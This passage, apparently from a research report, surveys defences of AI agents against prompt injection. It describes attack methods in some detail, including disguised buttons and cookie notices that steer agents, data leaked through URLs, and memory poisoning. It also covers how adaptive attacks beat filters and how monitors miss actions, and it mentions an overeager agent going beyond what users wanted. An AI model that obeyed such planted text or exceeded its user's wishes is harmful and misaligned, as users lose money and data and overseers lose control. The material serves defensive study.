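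The competition's attack success rates also depend on who was attacking, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the competition, and GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red teamers. A stronger attacker with the same information can evidently do much better than the competition's averages suggest.

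The researchers then ran 2,679 successful attack texts against every model to test whether an attack on one would work on another. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with only small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

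Attackers can practise cheaply and unnoticed on a free model at home, but this prepares them poorly for attacking the best-defended agents. To beat those, they probably have to practise on the agents themselves, where the developer may notice. Once someone has succeeded, however, attacking most weaker models takes almost no extra work.

### Results for newer models

Models have improved a great deal since the competition. The table gives success rates for attackers, so lower is better.

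| Model | Developer's own test | Gray Swan test, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% per attempt | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% per attempt | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% per attempt, in a browser | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% across 129 browser scenarios | 2.0% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report issued with the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the 3.77 per cent figure for Sol. It also reports that Sol failed on only about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, in which the hostile text comes from the user. Hostile text is evidently harder to resist when it arrives through web pages and tools.

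Astra's failure rate is about one-eighteenth of Sol's on OpenAI's own test, but about a third of Sol's on Gray Swan's. The tests count success differently, but the gap between these results is large enough to suggest that Astra may also have become especially good at resisting GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI uses both to train and to test its models. Gray Swan's test is probably the better guide to how Astra would fare against unfamiliar attackers.

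Even the outside test may overstate how well new models resist attacks. Its 1,810 texts were selected from competitions held earlier in 2026 and had been written to beat the models of that time, so it measures how well old attacks work on a new model. An attacker who could revise the texts against Astra itself would presumably do better.

Anthropic's results depend heavily on the safeguards around the model. VentureBeat reported from the May 2026 system card that Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8 obeyed planted text in 31.5 per cent of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, that result would be compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2 per cent of scenarios, so The Decoder's suggestion that Anthropic might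 have solved the problem for browsers is premature. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

Google's models have improved too, though the comparable figures predate Gemini 4. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their collection of successful attacks against Gemini, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its models against such attacks.

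### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can study a new defence before deciding how to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025, is the main study of such attacks. The researchers tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safety rules). They tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

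The original figures covered only attacks that existed before the defence did, and a defence can stop all of those while still being easy to beat with a new one. Those figures may still be roughly right for an attacker who copies phrases from a forum, but the later figures are much closer for one who is willing to spend a few days on a particular defence.

Developers have since used adaptive attackers on their own models before release. One of these, GPT-Red, revises its texts in response to what the agent does, and its success rate has fallen with each new generation of OpenAI's models. This decline is better evidence than results from a fixed list of attacks would be, although the models had trained against GPT-Red. Independent researchers' attacks still sometimes succeed. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that adapts to the agent's responses and succeeded in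 32 per cent of cases on a test of tool-using agents in November 2026.

OpenAI's experiment with a vending machine shows how an attacker might adapt without alerting the defender. An AI agent ran the machine in the company's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation of it. It then attacked the real agent and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. Almost all the failures happened in the simulation, where the machine's owner could not have seen them. A real attacker would need a good enough copy to practise on, and building one is part of the effort of an attack.

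A theorem explains why one type of filter can never be perfect. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a program that rewrites every prompt before the model receives it. They give each prompt x a danger score f(x), and count the prompt as safe if its score is below a threshold τ. A designer would like the wrapper D to have three properties:

- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
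- It preserves utility, meaning that safe prompts pass through unchanged, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- It is complete, meaning that every prompt is safe after rewriting, so f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

No wrapper can have all three properties, according to the theorem. This holds when the danger score is itself continuous, both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning it isn't split into separate pieces.

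Because the space of prompts is connected, some sequence of safe prompts converges to a prompt z whose score is exactly τ. The wrapper leaves every prompt in the sequence unchanged, and because it is continuous, it must leave z unchanged too. But z's score is not below the threshold τ, so the wrapper is incomplete.

This result is modest by itself, because z is only on the edge of being unsafe. Bhatt and colleagues also show that if danger rises steeply enough beyond the edge, a whole region of prompts remains unsafe after rewriting. A continuous space may not describe written language, which comes in separate words. They also prove a related result for finite sets of prompts, where a complete defence has to rewrite some different prompts identically and so loses information.

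The theorem does not apply to most of the defences above. It does not cover adversarial training, which changes the model, or classifiers that reject text outright, which are not continuous. A developer can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up some utility, for example by having the shopping agent's filter delete every review that mentions payment, including the honest ones. The theorem shows that a dangerous prompt exists but does not establish how long an attacker would need to find it, so it is compatible with trying to raise attackers' effort without expecting to stop every attack.

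### Why a working text differs from a picked lock

The effort of fooling a model falls mainly on whoever first finds a text that works. That text can then go on 1,000 pages in an afternoon, and every agent that reads them may be running the same model. The finder may also give or sell the text to others, as sellers of ready-made attack tools offer to do. Burglars share techniques too, but each still has to do the physical work of breaking into every house.

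When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time, though at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. Such failures would hardly discourage an attacker who could try the same text on many agents at once.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied how successful attack texts pass from one person to another. They analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024 in Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player protects a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model. Other players try to break in by submitting text that makes the model say "access granted". Players who are attacked can afterwards read the full text of the attack and its result.

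When an attack broke a player's defence, that player used the same text against someone else within a week in 10.0 per cent of cases. To check that players were not just copying whatever was in circulation, the researchers matched each text with others that were circulating among similar players at the same time but had not reached that player. The players used only 0.03 per cent of those. They also reused less than 1 per cent of the attacks that had failed against them. Of the reuse that occurred within two weeks, 81 per cent took place on the first day.

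A failed attack took its author some effort, and people who saw it fail seldom adopted it, while successful attacks gained new users. In 23.2 per cent of the successful break-ins of this type, attackers used text they had first received from someone else. A defence that stops most attacks may therefore slow the spread of techniques as well as prevent immediate losses.

Copying was probably more common in the game than it would be on the web, because players had permission to attack each other and earned points for it, and most of the reuse came from people who were already attacking. The woman whose agent follows instructions in a kettle review is unlikely to start planting reviews herself, and may never see the text. Real attackers would more often learn from each other or from published research. The models that guarded the accounts, mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo, are also years old and were much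 easier to fool than current ones, so the study is better evidence about how people respond to a working attack than about how often such attacks now succeed.

The players also learned from the same records how to defend themselves. After a break-in, 78 per cent of those who returned to the game within a week changed their defences. The success rate of close variants of the original attack then fell by 24.5 percentage points against them, relative to other players. Chen and colleagues could not assign the changes at random, but the comparison with other players over the same period makes it unlikely that the fall was due to a general decline in these attacks.

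Each Tensor Trust player had to repair one account, but a developer can retrain a model once and protect everyone who uses it, as OpenAI did when it sent its retrained agent to all Atlas users. Lock makers can't do this because they can't change the locks already on people's doors. Attacks also spread easily, so developers need to learn of them early. A developer who hears of a new attack within hours may be able to make it useless before many people have copied it, but one who hears months later will be repairing damage already done.

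For that reason, people who publish attacks have to consider who will read them. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 successful attacks on Qwen, none of which had worked on any closed model. They privately gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models, and shared the full collection with the British and American government institutes. Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools could describe an attacker's technique to the victim without reproducing the text. Nobody has tested whether victims could repair their defences as well from a description as from the original text.

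## Raising effort by isolating untrusted text and checking what leaves

Training and filtering aim to keep an attacker from fooling the model. Developers can also assume that an attacker has already fooled it, and limit what happens next. Two of Cornish and Clarke's techniques for raising effort suit this approach. The first is access control, such as a card reader that keeps people out of places where they have no business. For an agent, this means keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. The second is exit screening, such as shop tags that set off an alarm at the door. An agent's developers can similarly have messages, payments and web requests checked before they leave the system.

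Attackers can find wording that gets past a hardened model by trial and error, then pass it on to others. Isolation makes that search less useful. If the agent has no means of sending email during a task, no wording will make it send one, and attackers have to find something harmful among the actions that remain.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can reliably meet this standard, so each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility.

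| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches the user's request to one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, because the model does not read them |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of actions before reading any outside text | Change the contents of those actions, such as the body of an email |
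| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a second, without tools, reads untrusted text and stores its answers where the first cannot see them | Falsify the stored answers |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then calls tools and isolated models | Falsify the values that the program handles |
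| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has produced a first action, such as a database query | Influence that first action, if the user pasted the text into the prompt, but not the final reply |

Map-reduce would suit the kettle reviews. A separate model could read each review and return only a score from one to five, and ordinary software could average the scores. The hostile review could then at most earn its product five stars, which its author could have achieved anyway by writing a glowing review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that searches files for invoices. At worst, the agent mistakes a malicious file for an invoice, which an attacker could achieve by supplying an actual invoice. But scores leave out detail, so an agent that receives only scores cannot tell the woman that several buyers complained about the lid.

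Planning first is more flexible but leaves the attacker more opportunities. If a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to her boss, text in a calendar entry cannot add a second recipient, but it can change the message her boss receives.

### CaMeL and the kettle

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published CaMeL, the best-known code-then-execute system, in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL would handle the woman's request for a kettle under £40 in four stages.

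1. A privileged model receives her request and a description of the available tools, but no web content. It writes a program that searches for kettles, has a second model extract each one's price and rating, discards any above £40, and orders the best-rated one to her home address.
2. The second, quarantined model reads the listings and reviews. It has no tools, and the privileged model never sees its answers.
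3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, labels every value with its origin and with who may see it. A value computed from a review keeps the review's label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with fixed rules. One rule might require the delivery address to come from the user's account. Another might forbid sending text from her mailbox to an address found on a web page. If a call breaks a rule, the interpreter can block it or ask the user to confirm, according to the technology news site TechSpot.

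If the hostile review tells agents to forward the user's email, the quarantined model may accept the instruction, but it has no email tool, and the program contains no step that sends mail. If the review supplies a different delivery address, the rule about addresses stops the order. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses a similar example, in which planted text changes the recipient of a message. The attacker can still lie about the kettle to influence which one the agent buys. But to profit from that, they need their own listing for a kettle under £40, which takes more work than posting a review.

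The plan protects control flow, meaning which actions the agent takes and in what order. The labels and rules protect data flow, meaning the values that go into those actions. Researchers often test CaMeL without rules because any choice of rules would be somewhat arbitrary. Those tests measure only the protection of control flow.

CaMeL can also leak information indirectly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes two such leaks that CaMeL's developers demonstrated. In one, the attacker provokes an error that reveals private data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the restricted form of Python used for the programs, because its error handling makes it hard to prove where information can go. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

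### What isolation costs

The usual test for such systems is the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 user tasks and 70 tools in simulated settings such as an office, a bank and a Slack workspace. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens.

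Other researchers have measured larger losses. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with five models on multi-step professional tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write code for data it will never see, and stronger models are better at this. Even so, the researchers had to add a description of every tool's output format, which an ordinary agent could have worked out by reading the output.

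This is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner cannot see the screen and must plan for everything that might appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the average plan had 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The researchers report keeping up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the 109 tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the isolated version succeeded on its first attempt 28 per cent of the time. The first-attempt rate is more relevant to shopping, where users don't want an agent to attempt the same purchase five times.

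Progent is a lighter system that can work with an existing agent. It checks each tool call against rules about which tools and inputs the task requires. A language model writes these rules from the user's request and can loosen them as the task proceeds, so an attacker might try to manipulate that model instead of the agent.

*Adaptive Evaluation*, published by LaunchSafe Research in June 2026, tested this possibility. The attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already approved. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment three times.

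| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed, Slack | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Tasks completed, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, whereas Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks had broken most of the filters and trained defences they were tested against. *Adaptive Evaluation* warns against reading too much into this contrast. The gentler wording meant for the rule-writing model probably also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The researchers used only eight user tasks per setting and did not try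 an attack refined by automated search or one that used only permitted actions. LaunchSafe also builds its own security tools on the same principle.

The office tasks pull the averages down, because the small model ignored planted text there even without a defence. With those tasks left out, Progent cut the standard attack's success rate from about 39 to 6 per cent. But Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and with it the agent completed fewer than half as many Slack tasks as before, though about as many banking tasks. A company could reasonably use such a defence for payments but not for office chat.

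### Checking links on the way out

Links are among the shopping agent's sinks. If planted text gets the agent to open a link with the woman's home address in the URL, the site's owner can read the address in the server's logs. Loading an embedded image with such a URL leaks the address in the same way, and she probably wouldn't notice.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that Safe Url checks whether the exact web address was already public. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records addresses it finds on the open web, much as a search engine does. An address that was public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. OpenAI chose this check over a list of reputable sites because many reputable sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many false alarms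 that people might learn to click through them.

The system automatically opens any address the agent requests that is in this record. If the address is missing, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and waits for a decision. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that the system may show the user the information that would be sent, or block the request outright. The same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, which compiles reports from online sources.

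ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to a site that has asked OpenAI not to index it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*. As more site owners opt out, users will see more warnings about ordinary shops.

Safe Url cannot tell whether a page is honest, and some leaks can still get past it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an attacker may own many pages that the crawler has already recorded, so the agent's choice of which ones to open can leak information a little at a time. The blog's author, who first reported the underlying problem to OpenAI in 2023, considers the new check a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex. He also suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address repeatedly in one session. He adds that a check works only where developers install it, and that an earlier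 version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

Other ways of sending data out need their own checks. An email to a kettle seller could contain the same secrets as a link, and a check on web addresses would not examine it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* makes a similar point about sandboxes, which restrict a program to certain resources. If the sandbox permits email, planted text can still cause the agent to send secrets in a plausible-looking message.

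### Nine ways in which attacks differ

Whether isolation works depends on the attack. *The Devil is in the Context* classifies attacks along nine dimensions, each with two categories, and includes a dimension only if it affects which defences work.

| Dimension | The two categories |
|---|---|
| Source label | The system treats the source as untrusted, or as trusted |
| Fragmentation | One text contains the whole attack, or several texts contain parts of it |
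| Visibility | The user can see the text, or it is hidden |
| Interpretability | A person could understand it directly, or would have to decode or translate it |
| Conditionality | It applies at once, or only if some condition holds |
| Agent state | It affects the current session, or changes the agent's memory or settings |
| Topic | It concerns something unrelated to the user's task, or the task itself |
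| Intended effect | It changes which actions the agent takes, or only their contents |
| Original task | It disrupts the user's task, or leaves it intact |

Isolation works best against attacks in which an untrusted source tries to add an action, such as a kettle review that tells the agent to forward email. It is weaker when the attack changes only the contents of an expected action or comes from a source the system trusts. Benchmarks test some of these cases poorly. In nine benchmarks, the researchers found no examples of 19 of the 144 possible pairs of categories, and most of the missing pairs combined two of the less common categories.

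To see what such gaps might hide, the researchers rewrote 40 AgentDojo office attacks to be conditional, related to the user's task, and aimed only at content. Without any added defence, GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted all 40 originals, but seven of the new versions succeeded. CaMeL reduced that to one but completed only 11 of the user's 40 tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete planted instructions, let three attacks through and completed 36 tasks. A difference of two attacks is too small to show that CaMeL was safer here, but 25 fewer completed tasks is a large loss.

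### False data inside an approved plan

An attacker can misuse an expected action without giving the agent any instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates attacks that exploit how software presents a page or an email to a model. The software adds trustworthy details, such as who wrote a comment or which number belongs to which button, and uses punctuation and layout to separate them from strangers' text. A language model interprets this formatting less strictly than a conventional program does, so a comment that imitates it can pass for a trustworthy detail.

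In a shopping example, the user asked only for a summary of product reviews. One review imitated a "read more" button but used the number that identified the real purchase button. The agent clicked it to continue reading and bought the product. The attack worked on three agents, including Claude in Chrome, but failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an outsider would struggle to guess.

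Choi and colleagues then added 108 attacks of this type to AgentDojo and tested them on an agent using GPT-5.2. Ordinary planted instructions had succeeded against the same agent only 0.2 per cent of the time.

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
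| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

A filter trained to detect planted instructions caught none of the 108 attacks, since they contained nothing it would recognise. CaMeL without rules let 25 per cent through, because the quarantined model extracted false values and the program used them as planned. Adding rules hardly helped at first, because a programming error was removing the labels the rules relied on. The strict version, which also tracks indirect influence between values, stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Random suffixes had almost no downside and stopped two-fifths of the attacks that had previously worked, so they are a sensible first step for developers who find strict tracking impractical.

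Attackers can also exploit the choices within a plan. A plan for browsing the web might include closing any cookie notice that appears. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because the attacker sends the agent down a path the planner had already approved.

An attack that exploits cookie notices requires little knowledge of what the user wants, because almost every browsing plan deals with them. Foerster and colleagues expect that misdirecting a bank transfer would take several coordinated deceptions, tailored to a particular plan. Isolation therefore adds the least effort to attacks on common routines and the most to attacks on specific, valuable tasks, which favours the user.

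*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such attacks. The attacks succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8 per cent against the isolated design, which had no rules about data. The paper also introduces COBRA, which sets separate limits for each branch before the agent reads anything. COBRA checks outgoing web requests instead of clicks, because the same click can open a preview on one page and submit a payment on another. If the plan needs a critical value, such as an account number, that no trusted source supplies, COBRA prompts the user for it before starting.

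COBRA stopped every attack on the benchmark and kept 97 per cent of the agent's usefulness. This is an unusually good result, but the same team designed both the attacks and the defence. On four older benchmarks, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. Its detailed checks require an approved description of what each site can do. Without one, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. It also cannot verify whether the condition for taking a branch is true. COBRA could stop the cookie branch of the kettle plan from leading to a stranger's site. But if the plan allowed a substitute when the first choice was sold out, a false sold-out notice could still steer the woman's agent to a worse kettle.

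### When untrusted text gets a trusted label

Any system that isolates untrusted text must first identify it. CaMeL and similar systems treat the user's own request as trusted, but a user may paste in something a stranger wrote. *Adaptive Evaluation* adds that FIDES, another system that labels data, treats a value as trusted if a developer forgot to label it.

Labels can also disappear when an agent stores information. *The Devil is in the Context* describes a demonstration in which a document about Albert Einstein planted a lasting instruction in the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot summarised the document correctly, asked whether the summary was useful, and stored the instruction when the user answered. The instruction then influenced later conversations, with no label to show that it came from a stranger. In another case, someone hid instructions in a skill, a package of guidance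 that users install for their agent and therefore already trust.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how a label can be lost between agents that are each secure alone. They connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that read a database, and one that sent notifications. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. Text planted in the database contained an instruction to send a copy to an outside email address. The first two agents followed their plans because their planners never saw the text. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the entire request as the user's and added an email to the outside address.

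Such failures were rare in the researchers' larger test. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately, and never when the agents sent data through a separate channel from instructions. The attacks came from a fixed list, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any isolation, so the test provides little evidence about determined attackers. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, every chain of separately protected agents that reads any untrusted data has some task for which this failure is possible. The separate channel removes the cause, and it reduced task completion by only about three further percentage points.

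### Tasks that depend on a stranger's instructions

If the kettle arrives broken, the woman may ask her agent to follow the seller's instructions for returning it, which might include filling in a form, paying for postage or signing in to another site. The planner has to decide whether to allow these steps before the agent reads the instructions. A dishonest seller can exploit any steps it allows, but the agent cannot return the kettle without them. *Adaptive Evaluation* calls this the deepest open problem in the area and gives the example of adding an event to a calendar whenever an email turns out to be a meeting request. For now, systems such as CaMeL ask the user to approve the action, so the protection depends on how carefully the user checks it.

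Even a correct label on the seller's message would not tell the agent whether the postage fee was genuine, as with the travel refund in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's example. Controlling the agent's actions also does not prevent a hostile page from producing a misleading summary for the user, a problem that CaMeL's developers explicitly do not try to solve.

Foerster and colleagues are fairly optimistic about how many tasks isolation can cover. They found that much work on a screen is more predictable than it looks, and they expect better planners to close more of the gap. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer to build narrow agents whose possible actions the developer knows in advance. Both approaches are reasons to let the agent make the purchase but have the woman handle the return herself, at least when the seller is a stranger. The steps for buying a kettle are much the same every time,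 but the seller chooses the steps for returning it.

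## Raising the risk of being noticed, stopped or punished

When an agent cannot tell whether a seller's instructions for returning a kettle are genuine, it may ask the buyer to decide, which makes her a guardian. An attacker who meets a guardian runs several risks. A person or program may notice the attempt and stop it, a web host may remove the attacker's site, a marketplace may close the account that posted the review, or a court may punish the attacker. A blocked attempt does the attacker very little harm if the text stays on the page for the next agent. Losing a site does more harm and a criminal conviction far more, but both are less likely.

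### Why certainty matters more than severity

Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews decades of research and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters offenders more than the severity of the punishment. When gun offenders in Richmond, Virginia, began to face much longer federal sentences, the threat had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law did reduce arrests by about 20 per cent among people who already had two strikes, but imprisoning people for 25 years or more probably cost far more than the avoided crimes would have. Policing has more consistent effects. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at crime hot spots, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. NSI (2024) also ranks certainty first, followed by the speed of punishment and then its severity. It adds that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect how frequently they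 break rules.

Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence persuades people not to try. He finds only limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. One of his historical examples suggests that visible police deter some crimes more than others. In September 1944, German forces occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud changed less. A hostile kettle review is closer to fraud than to robbery, and its author doesn't work in a public place where a visible officer could discourage them.

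Nagin also points out that the certainty of punishment is a product of several probabilities. An attacker ends up in court only if someone notices the attempt, someone reports it, investigators trace it to a person, and a prosecutor brings a case. If, for illustration, the chances of these steps are 90, 10, 10 and 50 per cent, each given the one before, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.45 per cent. Longer sentences would not change this figure, and a monitor that noticed 99 per cent of attempts would raise it only to about 0.5 per cent. Doubling the share of noticed attempts that people report would raise it to 0.9 per cent.

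### Monitors and people who approve actions

Developers use both software and people as guardians. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes automated systems that scan for and block attacks, and agents that ask the user to confirm consequential actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. A careful user would check the product, price and delivery address before confirming the kettle purchase.

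The best measurements of whether people do this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask for approval by default before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off, which suggests that many people found them tiresome.

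Anthropic also tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after they had seen 50 or more requests.

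Auto mode gives these decisions to a classifier instead. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6 per cent.

The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a less favourable result. The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

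Those 52 actions came from an overeager agent, not from attackers. To test attacks that use planted text, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence for the monitor, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when the model had full access, and 5.83 per cent when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. The reviewer stopped about 70 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

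Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the web pages the agent reads, so attackers cannot use text planted on a page to persuade it. An attempt to send passwords to an unfamiliar site looks wrong regardless of what the page contains. The same design probably makes the classifier weak against false data, such as a wrong account number on an invoice that the user has asked the agent to pay.

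People seem to pay more attention to decisions that cover more. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, but 3 per cent of its individual requests. Many of the plan rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than vigilance, but they suggest that people read the plans. A shopping agent would make better use of the woman's attention by asking once, just before it pays, than by asking before every click.

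A monitor that only blocks an action protects the user, but the attacker loses just one attempt. The attacker faces a larger risk if the monitor also records which page the text that prompted the action came from, and someone acts on the record, for example by warning other agents or reporting the page to its host.

### Losing the site or the account

Ife and colleagues compare users who flag bad content on websites with residents who watch their street. Flagging can work for a strange review that shoppers can read, but it works poorly for text that browsers never display, because visitors can't see it. Most of what people have planted is hidden in this way.

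Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that site owners were already using white text on a white background to improve their search rankings 25 years ago. Google's spam policies prohibit hiding text to manipulate rankings, and a site that breaks them can rank lower or disappear from the results. It would be natural to apply a similar penalty to text that is hidden from people but aimed at agents.

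Such a penalty hurts more when the site is worth more to its owner. A new domain name often costs about $10 a year, so the maker of the $3 false licence could pay for one with four sales. With ten lures in place, that attacker could also lose a few and carry on. A good position in search results would take longer to replace, since a new site has to earn one. Removal also hurts more when it happens quickly. If a host removes the site within a day, the attacker may not make even four sales, but after six months the campaign will already have covered its costs.

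A spa that plants instructions telling AI agents to give it glowing reviews is easier to punish than an attacker with a disposable account, because it cannot change its name and address every week. A marketplace seller with years of good ratings is also easier to punish, because a new account would start without them. Someone who opens a free account to post one hostile review loses almost nothing when the marketplace closes it. The marketplace could change this by accepting reviews only from people who have bought the product, so that the attacker would have to make a purchase with each new account.

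### What courts have done

Courts have so far punished people who put their names on the documents in which they hid instructions. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a Brazilian case in which two lawyers used white text to tell a court's AI tools not to challenge their petition. Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the court fined the lawyers 10 per cent of the value of the claim and referred them for discipline.

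In August 2026, a Connecticut judge penalised the litigant who called his hidden text an audit, in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Bush and Gray believe this is the first American decision to penalise an attack of this kind on a court. The judge noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper. He withdrew the litigant's right to file electronically, so the litigant must now file in person and on paper. 404 Media adds that the court does not use AI to process documents, so the hidden instructions had no AI system to influence.

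Bush and Gray also discuss a civil suit, *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, filed in federal court in Massachusetts in June 2025. OpenEvidence alleges that someone used prompt injection to extract its trade secrets. No criminal prosecution for planting instructions in web pages or emails appears to have become public by late 2026.

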